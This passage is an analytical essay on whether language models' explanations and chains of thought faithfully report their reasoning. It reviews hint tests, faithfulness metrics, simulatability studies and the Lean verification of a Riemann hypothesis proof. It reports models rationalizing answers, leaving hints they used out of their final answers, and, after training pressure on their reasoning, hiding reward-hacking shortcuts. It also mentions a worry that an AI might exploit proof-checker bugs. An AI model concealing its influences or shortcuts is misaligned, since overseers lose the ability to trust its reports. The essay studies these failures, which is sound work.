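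Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. The tests gave widely different results. On sentence pairs, the chains of thought of Llama 2 7B passed the hint test 1% of the time and the added-mistake test 58% of the time. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, passed the hint and rewording tests 100% of the time and the other three tests of its chain of thought 0% of the time. GPT-2 got these scores because almost nothing the testers did changed its answers, and an unchanged answer counts as a pass on some tests and a failure on others.

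That disagreement means no single one of these scores can be treated as a model's overall faithfulness. The tests may still capture parts of it, because a hint test and an added-mistake test measure different things.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the "3" in "3!" mattered most to the answer and the "!" mattered most to the explanation, the score would be low. They think this gets closer to the model's internals, but accept that it still measures self-consistency. SHAP hides parts of the input and measures how the output probabilities change, so it does not examine the model's internals either.

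Siegel and colleagues reply that "faithfulness" is still appropriate. If a tester changes an input and the model's output probabilities change, "we have learned a property of the model's true reasoning process", namely that it depends on that input in that context. The tester can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One method that searched models' internal values for what they "know" to be true often detected unrelated features instead.

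Both sides are right, but about different claims. Siegel and colleagues are right about what an answer depends on. Lowering the loan shows a real dependence in each of the bank's two programs, even though they work differently. Parcalabescu and Frank are right about how a model reaches its answer, which the lookup table hides. For some purposes, dependence matters most. If a bank promises that its model does not use race or anything that stands in for it, a customer needs to know what the scores depend on, and may not care how the model computes them.

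Even dependence can be hard to establish by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a program first checks whether an applicant's loan is too large, and checks for missed payments only if it is not. If an applicant has both problems, the program flags them because of the loan size. If a tester then reduces the loan amount enough to pass the first check, the program still flags the applicant, now for missed payments. The test would suggest that the loan size did not matter, although it was the reason for the original flag.

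### Testing the tests

Tests of faithfulness are hard to check because researchers rarely know why a model gave an answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by making two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. In their example, one version takes Berlin to be the capital of France and the other takes it to be London. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" is a faithful explanation only for the first version. In the main experiments, they created the versions by putting the false facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves.

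They then counted how often each metric scored the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. Guessing would be right half the time. None of the seven metrics they tested beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. The table gives their results for chains of thought on simple factual questions, the task where they had the best evidence that their edits had worked.

| Metric | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
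| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Rewording it | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 |

The test that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time on one model but 28% on the other, which is worse than guessing. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated or garbled text may change a model's answer simply because it is unlike the text the model normally handles. Rewording and CC-SHAP gave steadier results here but were only slightly better than guessing.

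Metrics that give only a pass or a fail did much worse. The input-editing test scored 0.000 on every task, probably because both explanations in a pair got the same result, which the scoring counts as a failure. Because ties count as failures, a score of zero does not mean that a metric always favors the unfaithful explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava made the dots test pass-or-fail, its score on Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. These results are a good reason to prefer graded metrics.

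These results suggest that a single faithfulness score from these metrics shouldn't be trusted. The results come from two fairly small models, and on one task the edits often seem not to have worked, so they may not apply to the strongest systems. They also don't rule out testing outputs. The two versions of the model agree about Paris but should disagree about whether Berlin is the capital of France, so their answers to that question should show which explanation belongs to which version.

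Zaman and Srivastava included a test of prediction, which scored close to zero, but the task was to predict the answer to the *same* question. Both explanations make it obvious that the answer is "no", so the test could hardly distinguish them. The result is therefore weak evidence about tests that use related questions.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues' measure, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), does use related questions. It compares how accurately observers predict a model's answers with and without the model's explanations:

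NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose observers predict correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. They have gained 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 9 / 30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations eliminated 30% of the observers' errors. An improvement from 90% to 93% would also give 0.30, because the largest possible gain would be only 10 points. If explanations make predictions worse, NSG is negative.

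The experiment used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, on subjects including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. NSG was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of about 35%. More capable models did not always score higher, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score.

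NSG varied widely by topic, averaging 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions about the moral dilemmas much worse, with an NSG of −30%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers who see it make the wrong prediction. About 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. Some of those observers would presumably have been wrong without the explanation too, so this is not quite the rate at which explanations cause errors.

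One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. The model had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, so the stated principle cannot explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected either result. Even so, a behavioral test like this gives a strong reason to doubt a particular explanation without looking inside the model.

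### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations over those of other models. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families. Across the five families they tested, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

The advantage is statistically clear, but explanations from other models still produced roughly 90% of the gain, even though they were not reports of the target model's own process. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on a model's self-knowledge. The other models' explanations may have helped because language models tend to weigh the same factors, in which case the reasons they gave could also be approximately true of the target.

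Part of the gain also seems to come from correcting the observers, which were language models too and predicted changes in the target model's answers too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A simple warning against predicting too many changes might have achieved some of the same improvement.

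Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the same models' chains of thought. The explanations for users scored higher on NSG, even though a chain of thought is more closely connected to the process that produces the answer. The chains of thought were more than five times as long on average, so observers may have struggled to find the useful parts. NSG therefore seems to measure how much an observer can learn from a text, which is related to faithfulness but different from it.

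### What a better record would leave for explanations to add

Mayne and colleagues measured all these gains against observers who had seen only one earlier answer. They also ran a version with the Qwen 3 models in which observers saw no earlier answers, and the explanations still helped. But that is an easier comparison for explanations, and they did not try the harder one, in which observers see hundreds of past answers.

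The nearest evidence comes from comparing stronger and weaker observers. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by 11 or 12 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the two stronger ones by only about 5. The stronger observers had less room to improve, but this only partly explains the difference. The NSG formula, which accounts for room to improve, gives about 34% for the weaker observers and 24% for the stronger ones when applied to the reported accuracies. So the benefit shrinks, but doesn't disappear, as observers get better at using the information they already have. Adding a long record of answers might shrink it further.

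Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations made AI judges more accurate at predicting a model's behavior, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. Among the 28 people they tested, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4% but raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

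Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". Their experiments do not establish this, because the other models whose explanations they used for comparison were given only one question and one answer, not a record of the target model's behavior.

A high NSG is itself a record of behavior, which fits premise 3 of the argument for collapse. The score could lose its value if developers trained models to do well on such tests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for self-consistency and list faithful chains of thought as a possible benefit. Such training could raise a model's test scores by making it follow the reasons it gives, which would make its explanations true, or by teaching it to give reasons that fit its answers without describing how it reached them.

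The bank's two programs show that an explanation's faithfulness can differ greatly from how well it predicts other results. The table program's false explanation, that it compares the loan with half of the income, lets an observer predict every other result, so its NSG is 1. Mayne and colleagues call this score "perfectly faithful". A true explanation would be something like "I looked up an income of $92,000 and a loan of $92,000, and the entry was 'risky'." It wouldn't help an observer predict other results, so its NSG would be about 0.

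An officer who only wants to predict the table program's results would do better with the false explanation. But suppose the bank changes the form to accept incomes of up to $250,000. The rule program can handle the new applications, but the table program has no entries for them. An officer who knew about the table would foresee this problem, but neither the false explanation nor even a complete record of results from the old form would reveal it.

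## How often stated reasoning matches what produced the answer

The bank's table program misdescribes itself because somebody wrote its message that way, but language models can misdescribe their reasoning without anyone planning it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed two models a series of worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), and their chains of thought argued for it on other grounds without mentioning the pattern. Such a chain of thought is a *rationalization*, a justification that didn't produce the answer.

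The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's chains of thought short and checked whether its answers changed. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. So even within one model, written reasoning could have almost no effect on the answers to some tasks and a large effect on others. The models in both studies are now very old, but researchers still use versions of both designs.

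### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many current systems are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a hint test to two early ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The test used multiple-choice questions and hints that each pointed to one option. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored the option. Others involved something a user would badly want to know about, such as an answer that seemed to come from unauthorized access to a system.

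*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes results from Chen and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks that rewarded following a hint even if it was wrong. The model learned to follow the hints, but on most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

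Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models, but even the best model in this group did not acknowledge the hint about one time in ten.

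The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints about their supposed earlier answers. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so differences of a few points between models probably mean little.

### What models write while thinking and what they tell the user

A reasoning model produces thinking and a final answer, and users often see only the answer. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines this gap case by case in 10,506 responses where a model chose the wrong option that the hint favored. Young searched both the thinking and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

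| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint words in the thinking | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No hint words in the thinking | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of these cases, the answer contained no trace of a hint that the model had discussed while thinking. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers.

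Answers are much shorter than the thinking, so some of this gap comes from leaving out detail. But that would not explain why the gap varied so much with the kind of hint. Words about the professor appeared only in the thinking in 38.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% for words about improperly obtained answers. Young suggests that training is responsible. If rewards depend only on the final answer, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of the answer but keep it in the thinking, where it is useful. The study does not test this.

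Young's keyword search may count many texts that have nothing to do with the hint, because its keywords include "consistent", "pattern" and "source", which are common in any long piece of reasoning. Young considers the search conservative because it misses paraphrases. It would also count a model that mentions the professor's opinion only to dismiss it. On the professor hints, the search found a mention somewhere in 97.6% of cases, while the AI judge in *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged the hint in only 53.9%, so a mention of the hint is much easier to find than an admission that it affected the answer.

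Another problem is that the second study counts every response that matched the hint's wrong option as influenced, even if the model would have chosen that option anyway. A model that gets 20% of questions wrong without a hint would match a randomly chosen wrong option about 7% of the time. Young counted roughly 30% of responses as influenced, so a noticeable minority of those may be ordinary mistakes, with no influence for the model to report.

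### What silence about a hint shows

Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor favors option B. The model writes three true statements about photosynthesis that support B, then answers B. This reasoning fails the test because it omits the hint. But the hint may have worked by leading the model to write those statements, in which case the written reasoning still helped produce the answer.

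Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They ran hint tests on three small models, which omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested the failed chains of thought in two other ways. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer for more than 20% of these chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the other test, they trained the model to unlearn a single written step, then asked the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changed, the content of that step had presumably mattered. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed, though another model did much worse.

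The dots test is weak support because Zaman and Srivastava found, in their own comparison of faithfulness metrics, that it sometimes did worse than guessing. Their better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that bypasses it. They found that some of a hint's influence on the answer could pass through a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint, as in the photosynthesis example.

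They also asked whether a model that omits a hint would mention it if sampled more times. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and calculated how often a group of 16 would include at least one that mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the chains that omitted the hint were merely incomplete.

This is limited reassurance, because a group of 16 chains would include a mention of the hint about 89% of the time even if each chain had just a 13% chance of mentioning it. A user normally reads only one chain, and would usually miss the hint. For the other two models, the share of groups with a mention stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

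So a hint test shows that the reasoning omitted a relevant influence, but not that the stated steps had no effect on the answer. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wanted to learn. If a credit model's reasoning accurately works through an applicant's debts but omits that the applicant's postcode tipped the decision, it is fair to call the explanation incomplete, but the missing part is what a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know.

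### Reasoning as a report and as working

A chain of thought can be a *report* of how the model reached its answer, which is good if it is accurate. It can also be *working* that the model uses to reach the answer, like the intermediate figures in a long multiplication. Working can succeed without describing anything, just as a carried 1 affects the total without being a statement about the mind of the person who wrote it down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar proposal to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state".

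This distinction weakens the first premise of the argument for collapse, that the explanation a user receives is an output of some system. A chain of thought is an output, but the argument treats outputs as separate from the process that produced the answer, so that the user needs outside evidence to connect the two. If the model really used its written working to reach the answer, an officer who reads that working is looking at part of the process, much like an officer who follows a short decision tree.

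But the model also performs an enormous amount of unwritten computation between one word and the next, including whatever led it to favor those three statements about photosynthesis. The officer also needs to know whether the model used the written reasoning in this case, and whether the words contributed to the answer in the way they appear to. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence that the words do, though only in one older model answering multiple-choice questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, while rewording it left accuracy about the same as with the original wording. This suggests that the benefit came from the content rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

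All of this evidence comes from changing a text and observing the answers, so a defender of the collapse thesis could still call it a record of behavior. But the defender can no longer assume that a chain of thought only describes the process that produces the answer, because when a tester changes a line of the reasoning and the answer changes with it, the tester has intervened in that process.

### Why written steps matter more on hard tasks

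A model may not need written steps to add 2 and 3, but may depend heavily on them to solve a long puzzle. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps matter more when a task is hard for the model. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers and changed one step, such as by replacing a 2 with a 7 in a math problem. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from it.

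The model could continue as if the error were not there, identify and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Following the error is the clearest sign that the written steps constrain what comes next. The main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model.

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
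| Academic multiple-choice questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These three rows don't isolate the effect of difficulty, because Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in the math problems and verbal errors in the other tasks. They therefore tested the missing combinations. Verbal errors in the grade-school problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter far more than the kind of error.

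A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same trend. A small reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 showed a weaker trend and followed planted errors less often overall. It may have resisted the errors because it was better at checking its work, not because it ignored its reasoning.

The 3.9% is similarly limited, because a model that recovers from a planted error may still have relied on the original step. The 40.9% may instead overstate reliance, because a model that struggles with a task may go wrong after an interruption for reasons unrelated to the planted error. In one group of hard puzzles, human annotators judged that 40% of the continuations a keyword rule had labeled as following the error had in fact ignored it. Jia and Mu say this doesn't reverse the trend, but the exact figure for hard puzzles is probably less reliable than the others.

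If the trend holds more widely, users learn most from written reasoning about how the model reached its answer when the task is near the limit of the model's ability, which is also when the model is most likely to be wrong. On easy questions, the reasoning may be correct and agreeable but play almost no part in producing the answer. A track record on easy questions would therefore be a poor guide to how far reasoning can be trusted on hard ones, and vice versa.

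### Finding the steps that changed the outcome

Jia and Mu measure how a model reacts to errors that somebody else wrote. Du and colleagues instead ask which of the model's own steps made a difference. They call the importance of a step its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, the method of training a model with rewards. In their main analysis, it is the change that the step makes in the chance of reaching the final answer that the model actually gave:

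importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

They estimate these chances in four stages:

1. Take a finished chain of thought, divide it into steps and record its final answer.
2. Go to the end of a step, delete everything after it and let the model finish from there 50 separate times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the endings differ.
3. Count how many of the 50 attempts reach the recorded answer. If 26 do, the chance at that point is about 52%.
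4. Repeat this after every step. The difference between neighboring points is the importance of the step between them.

At 50 restarts per step, a chain of 300 steps needs about 15,000 restarts, and each estimate is still typically off by about 7 percentage points when the true chance is near 50%. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts across many steps. They call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 points.

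One of their examples is a competition geometry problem. One step in the model's reasoning raises the possibility of an error in the setup and proposes checking again. This step had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer. A later step raises the possibility that the coordinates of point A are wrong. This check uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps begin in almost the same way, and both look like careful self-checking that would reassure a reader.

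Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of the steps in one set of math solutions by Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. To test whether other language models could identify these steps from the text alone, Du and colleagues asked four of them, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of every step. Even the best judge scored only about one-ninth of the *noise ceiling*, which is roughly the score achieved by using half of the restarts to predict the results of the other half. Because the measurements are themselves uncertain, not even a perfect judge could match them exactly.

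Training helped, but unevenly. Du and colleagues trained versions of the same models on measured examples, then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each version rated most important. Of these steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in a correct one. For correct answers, chance would give about 2%, and the ceiling was 72%. The better result on wrong answers may partly reflect an easy clue, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer.

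These results do not quite show that readers cannot tell which steps an answer depends on, because Du and colleagues measure how much a step improved on what the model would probably have written anyway. By that measure, a step can be logically necessary and still have an importance of zero. In their example, a model works out a logical expression one part at a time. If the model is good enough to get each part right whenever it restarts, no single step changes its chance of success. Yet if it had written a different value for one part, it might have given the wrong answer.

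That also helps explain why the judges did so badly. To see that the check on point A mattered, a reader would need to know how likely the model was to find the sign error without it. That depends on the model's tendencies, which the sentence doesn't describe. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer without showing which steps mattered, so an officer could understand every line correctly and still not know which one changed the outcome.

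The method also shows that a chain of thought can pass a hint test by mentioning the hint even though no step in it changed the likely outcome. This gap in hint tests is the opposite of the one Zaman and Srivastava found. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3 1.7B stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong, sometimes adding a hint that the author was not. The hint reduced the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%, because it had often settled the answer before the reasoning began.

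With the small model's thinking mode on, the share of its responses that were likely to end correctly from the very first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins", which seems too strong. Every restart lets the model write a whole new chain of thought, so a high chance of success at the first step could just mean that the model reliably solves the problem by reasoning.

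### How training can change the record

If training changes how a model writes its reasoning, earlier results may no longer apply. Google's safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words connected with reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, although signs of the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

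The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20% of its tasks. A user who sees no mention of a shortcut and concludes that there was none would be wrong about 3% of the time at the earlier rate of unmentioned shortcuts and about 8% at the later one. The user would also see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might think the model had improved. A record of faithful explanations may therefore no longer be a reliable guide after a change in training, even when the explanations look the same or better.

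Letting graders see a model's written reasoning during training does not always visibly damage that reasoning. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning of recent models during some training, and Anthropic found the same in about 8% of training episodes for several of its models. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with its analysis. The effect presumably depends on what the graders reward and how often the reasoning affects their scores. Users outside the company will rarely know either, so the record that premise 3 of the argument for collapse relies on needs to include a date and model version.

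### Rationalization in people

Psychologists documented people giving inaccurate explanations of their own choices long before anyone worried about language models doing the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

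Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by drawing on general beliefs about what causes such behavior, without observing the cause in their own case. In several of their comparisons, outside observers asked to guess the participants' reasons gave much the same ones as the participants did. Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations from other models were nearly as useful as a model's own fits this pattern. Such an explanation can be correct, but only because the general belief is true of that case.

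In an experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. On many of the others, they readily gave reasons, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

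This evidence is stronger than a typical hint test in one respect, because it shows that the stated reason is false. A person who never chose the face with earrings cannot have chosen it for the earrings, whereas a model that omits a hint may still give reasons that played some part in its answer. But researchers can rerun a model 50 times from the moment before a decision, which they cannot do with a person, so they can measure a model's rationalizations far more thoroughly.

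Unfaithful self-explanation undermines trust in people just as much if that trust depends on taking their reasons as an accurate record of what caused their decisions. A loan officer who sincerely denies that an applicant's accent mattered could be as wrong as the shoppers were, which is one reason banks audit decisions as well as asking for reasons. But people's tendency to rationalize probably changes slowly, so experiments from 1977 are still informative about shoppers today. In Google's training run, by contrast, the rate of silent shortcuts more than tripled before training ended. A company can also deploy a single model to millions of users, exposing them all to the same change at once. Past experience with explanations is therefore a less stable basis for trusting a model's next version than for trusting a colleague next year.

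Johansson and colleagues could recognize a false reason without knowing anything about the participant's mind, because they had both photographs. Readers of a model's reasoning are sometimes in a similar position, when a stated reason is about something they can look up or work out themselves.

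## Explanations that people can check for themselves

Suppose an AI assistant advises against a loan and adds, "I have considered the risks carefully." The loan officer cannot check this claim directly. Because it is about the assistant's own thinking, the second premise of the argument for collapse fully applies, and the claim gives the officer no reason to trust the advice unless there is reason to think it describes that thinking faithfully.

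Suppose the assistant writes instead that repaying $92,000 over five years at 10% interest would cost about $1,955 a month, roughly a quarter of the applicant's $92,000 income. The officer can check this with a calculator. If the figure is right, it doesn't matter whether the assistant calculated it, remembered a similar case or guessed.

Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A citation is also easy to check if the reader opens it. The New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case was real only got another statement from the same source, when he could have searched a legal database for the case.

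Strictly speaking, these examples fall outside the second premise rather than refuting it, because it covers only trust in the process behind an output.

Most explanations are only partly checkable. The officer can confirm the monthly payment, but not the step from there to a 94% risk of default, which depends on how thousands of similar borrowers behaved. A list of accurate statements can also leave out something important, such as the applicant's other debts. Mathematical proofs are the most checkable explanations because a missing step is itself an error, so a complete check would find it.

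### A proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that does this, rejects any step that breaks a fixed set of rules. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding the argument's strategy, much as someone who knows only the rules of chess can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's game was legal.

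A day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish four things:

1. **The statement is right.** Otherwise, the files could prove something trivial under a famous name. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
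2. **The files compile.** Dozens of people reported that they did.
3. **The files prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official copies byte for byte. This also rules out cheating by altering a library definition so that the correct statement meant something easier to prove.

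Only the first of the four tasks requires a person to understand any mathematics. The statement is a few lines long, although it depends on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. A person can therefore check the proof in practice, despite its length.

These tests matter because "checked in Lean" can mean much less than passing them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, AI-generated Lean code needs tests like these before anyone relies on it, and in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. Until someone does, a reader has to take "checked in Lean" on trust, as they would a statement like "I have considered the risks carefully."

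A proof can also be fully checked before anyone fully understands it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. People usually want an explanation to give them both grounds for belief and understanding, but here mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and are still working out why.

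### What trust in a checking program rests on

If nobody reads the proof, people have to trust the programs that check it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem by using a computer to work through more cases than people could check by hand. Philosophers then began debating this kind of trust. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant relying on something like an experiment with a machine, and that this gave mathematics an empirical element.

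Tyler Burge, who defends a default right to believe rational sources, took a different view in a 1998 lecture on computer proof. He held that people can rely on a computer's result, as on another person's word, without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable. In his view, they need eyesight to read the output, but what they see on the screen doesn't help justify their belief in the theorem. A reason for doubt can override this default right, as it can with testimony.

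By the time of the Riemann proof, there had been such a reason. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people also worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen a system try this unless someone explicitly told it to. Even so, a mathematician who knew about the bugs needed more than a default right to believe the kernel.

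A proof checker's good record could be part of the reason to trust it. A checker fails when it accepts a proof of something false, so its record consists largely of failed attempts to make it do this. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attempts were. The years before 2026, when few bugs were reported, turned out to be weaker evidence than they seemed, because AI models soon found bugs that people had missed.

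Using several checkers makes an error less likely. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a certain kind of false proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. But if the fault is in Lean's logic, which both programs implement, they will make the same mistake, and adding more checkers won't help.

Understanding why a proof checker works can give people grounds for trust that its record cannot. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes a new checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false statement, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Tests cover only the inputs somebody has tried, but this guarantee covers every possible input, including a 17-million-line proof that nobody had imagined when Breitner and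 Claude built the checker.

Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that turns its code into a running program had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to help prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. The software for both languages is very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is safer than one that passes only one.

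Nobody has to take Claude's word for these results, even though Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and some of the checks on it. Claude found much of the proof, and checkers written by other programmers accepted it. Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's consistency, under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checks that consistency proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their own checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the tests.

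A smaller circularity is harder to remove. The official kernel checks con-leche's consistency proof, but con-leche was built because the official kernel had bugs. A false proof could be accepted if it happened to hit a remaining bug. This seems very unlikely, but part of the reason for thinking so is that the official kernel has held up well under heavy use and attack.

So experts trust the checkers partly because they understand the rules and have a proof about one program that applies them. For compilers and processors, they rely mainly on past performance. Most other people have neither the understanding nor the record to go on, and accept the theorem because mathematicians vouch for it. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, this trust is extrinsic because it comes from expert opinion.

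A defender of the collapse thesis could point out that trust in the proof depends partly on the checkers' record, but it doesn't depend on Claude's. So someone who thinks Claude is thoroughly unreliable has as much reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis as someone who admires Claude.

### Trust in an answer and trust in a system

The people who certified the proof took a precaution that illustrates this separation. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, they exported the proof as plain data and ran the checkers on that copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. They could therefore accept the theorem with full confidence without trusting the files that contained it.

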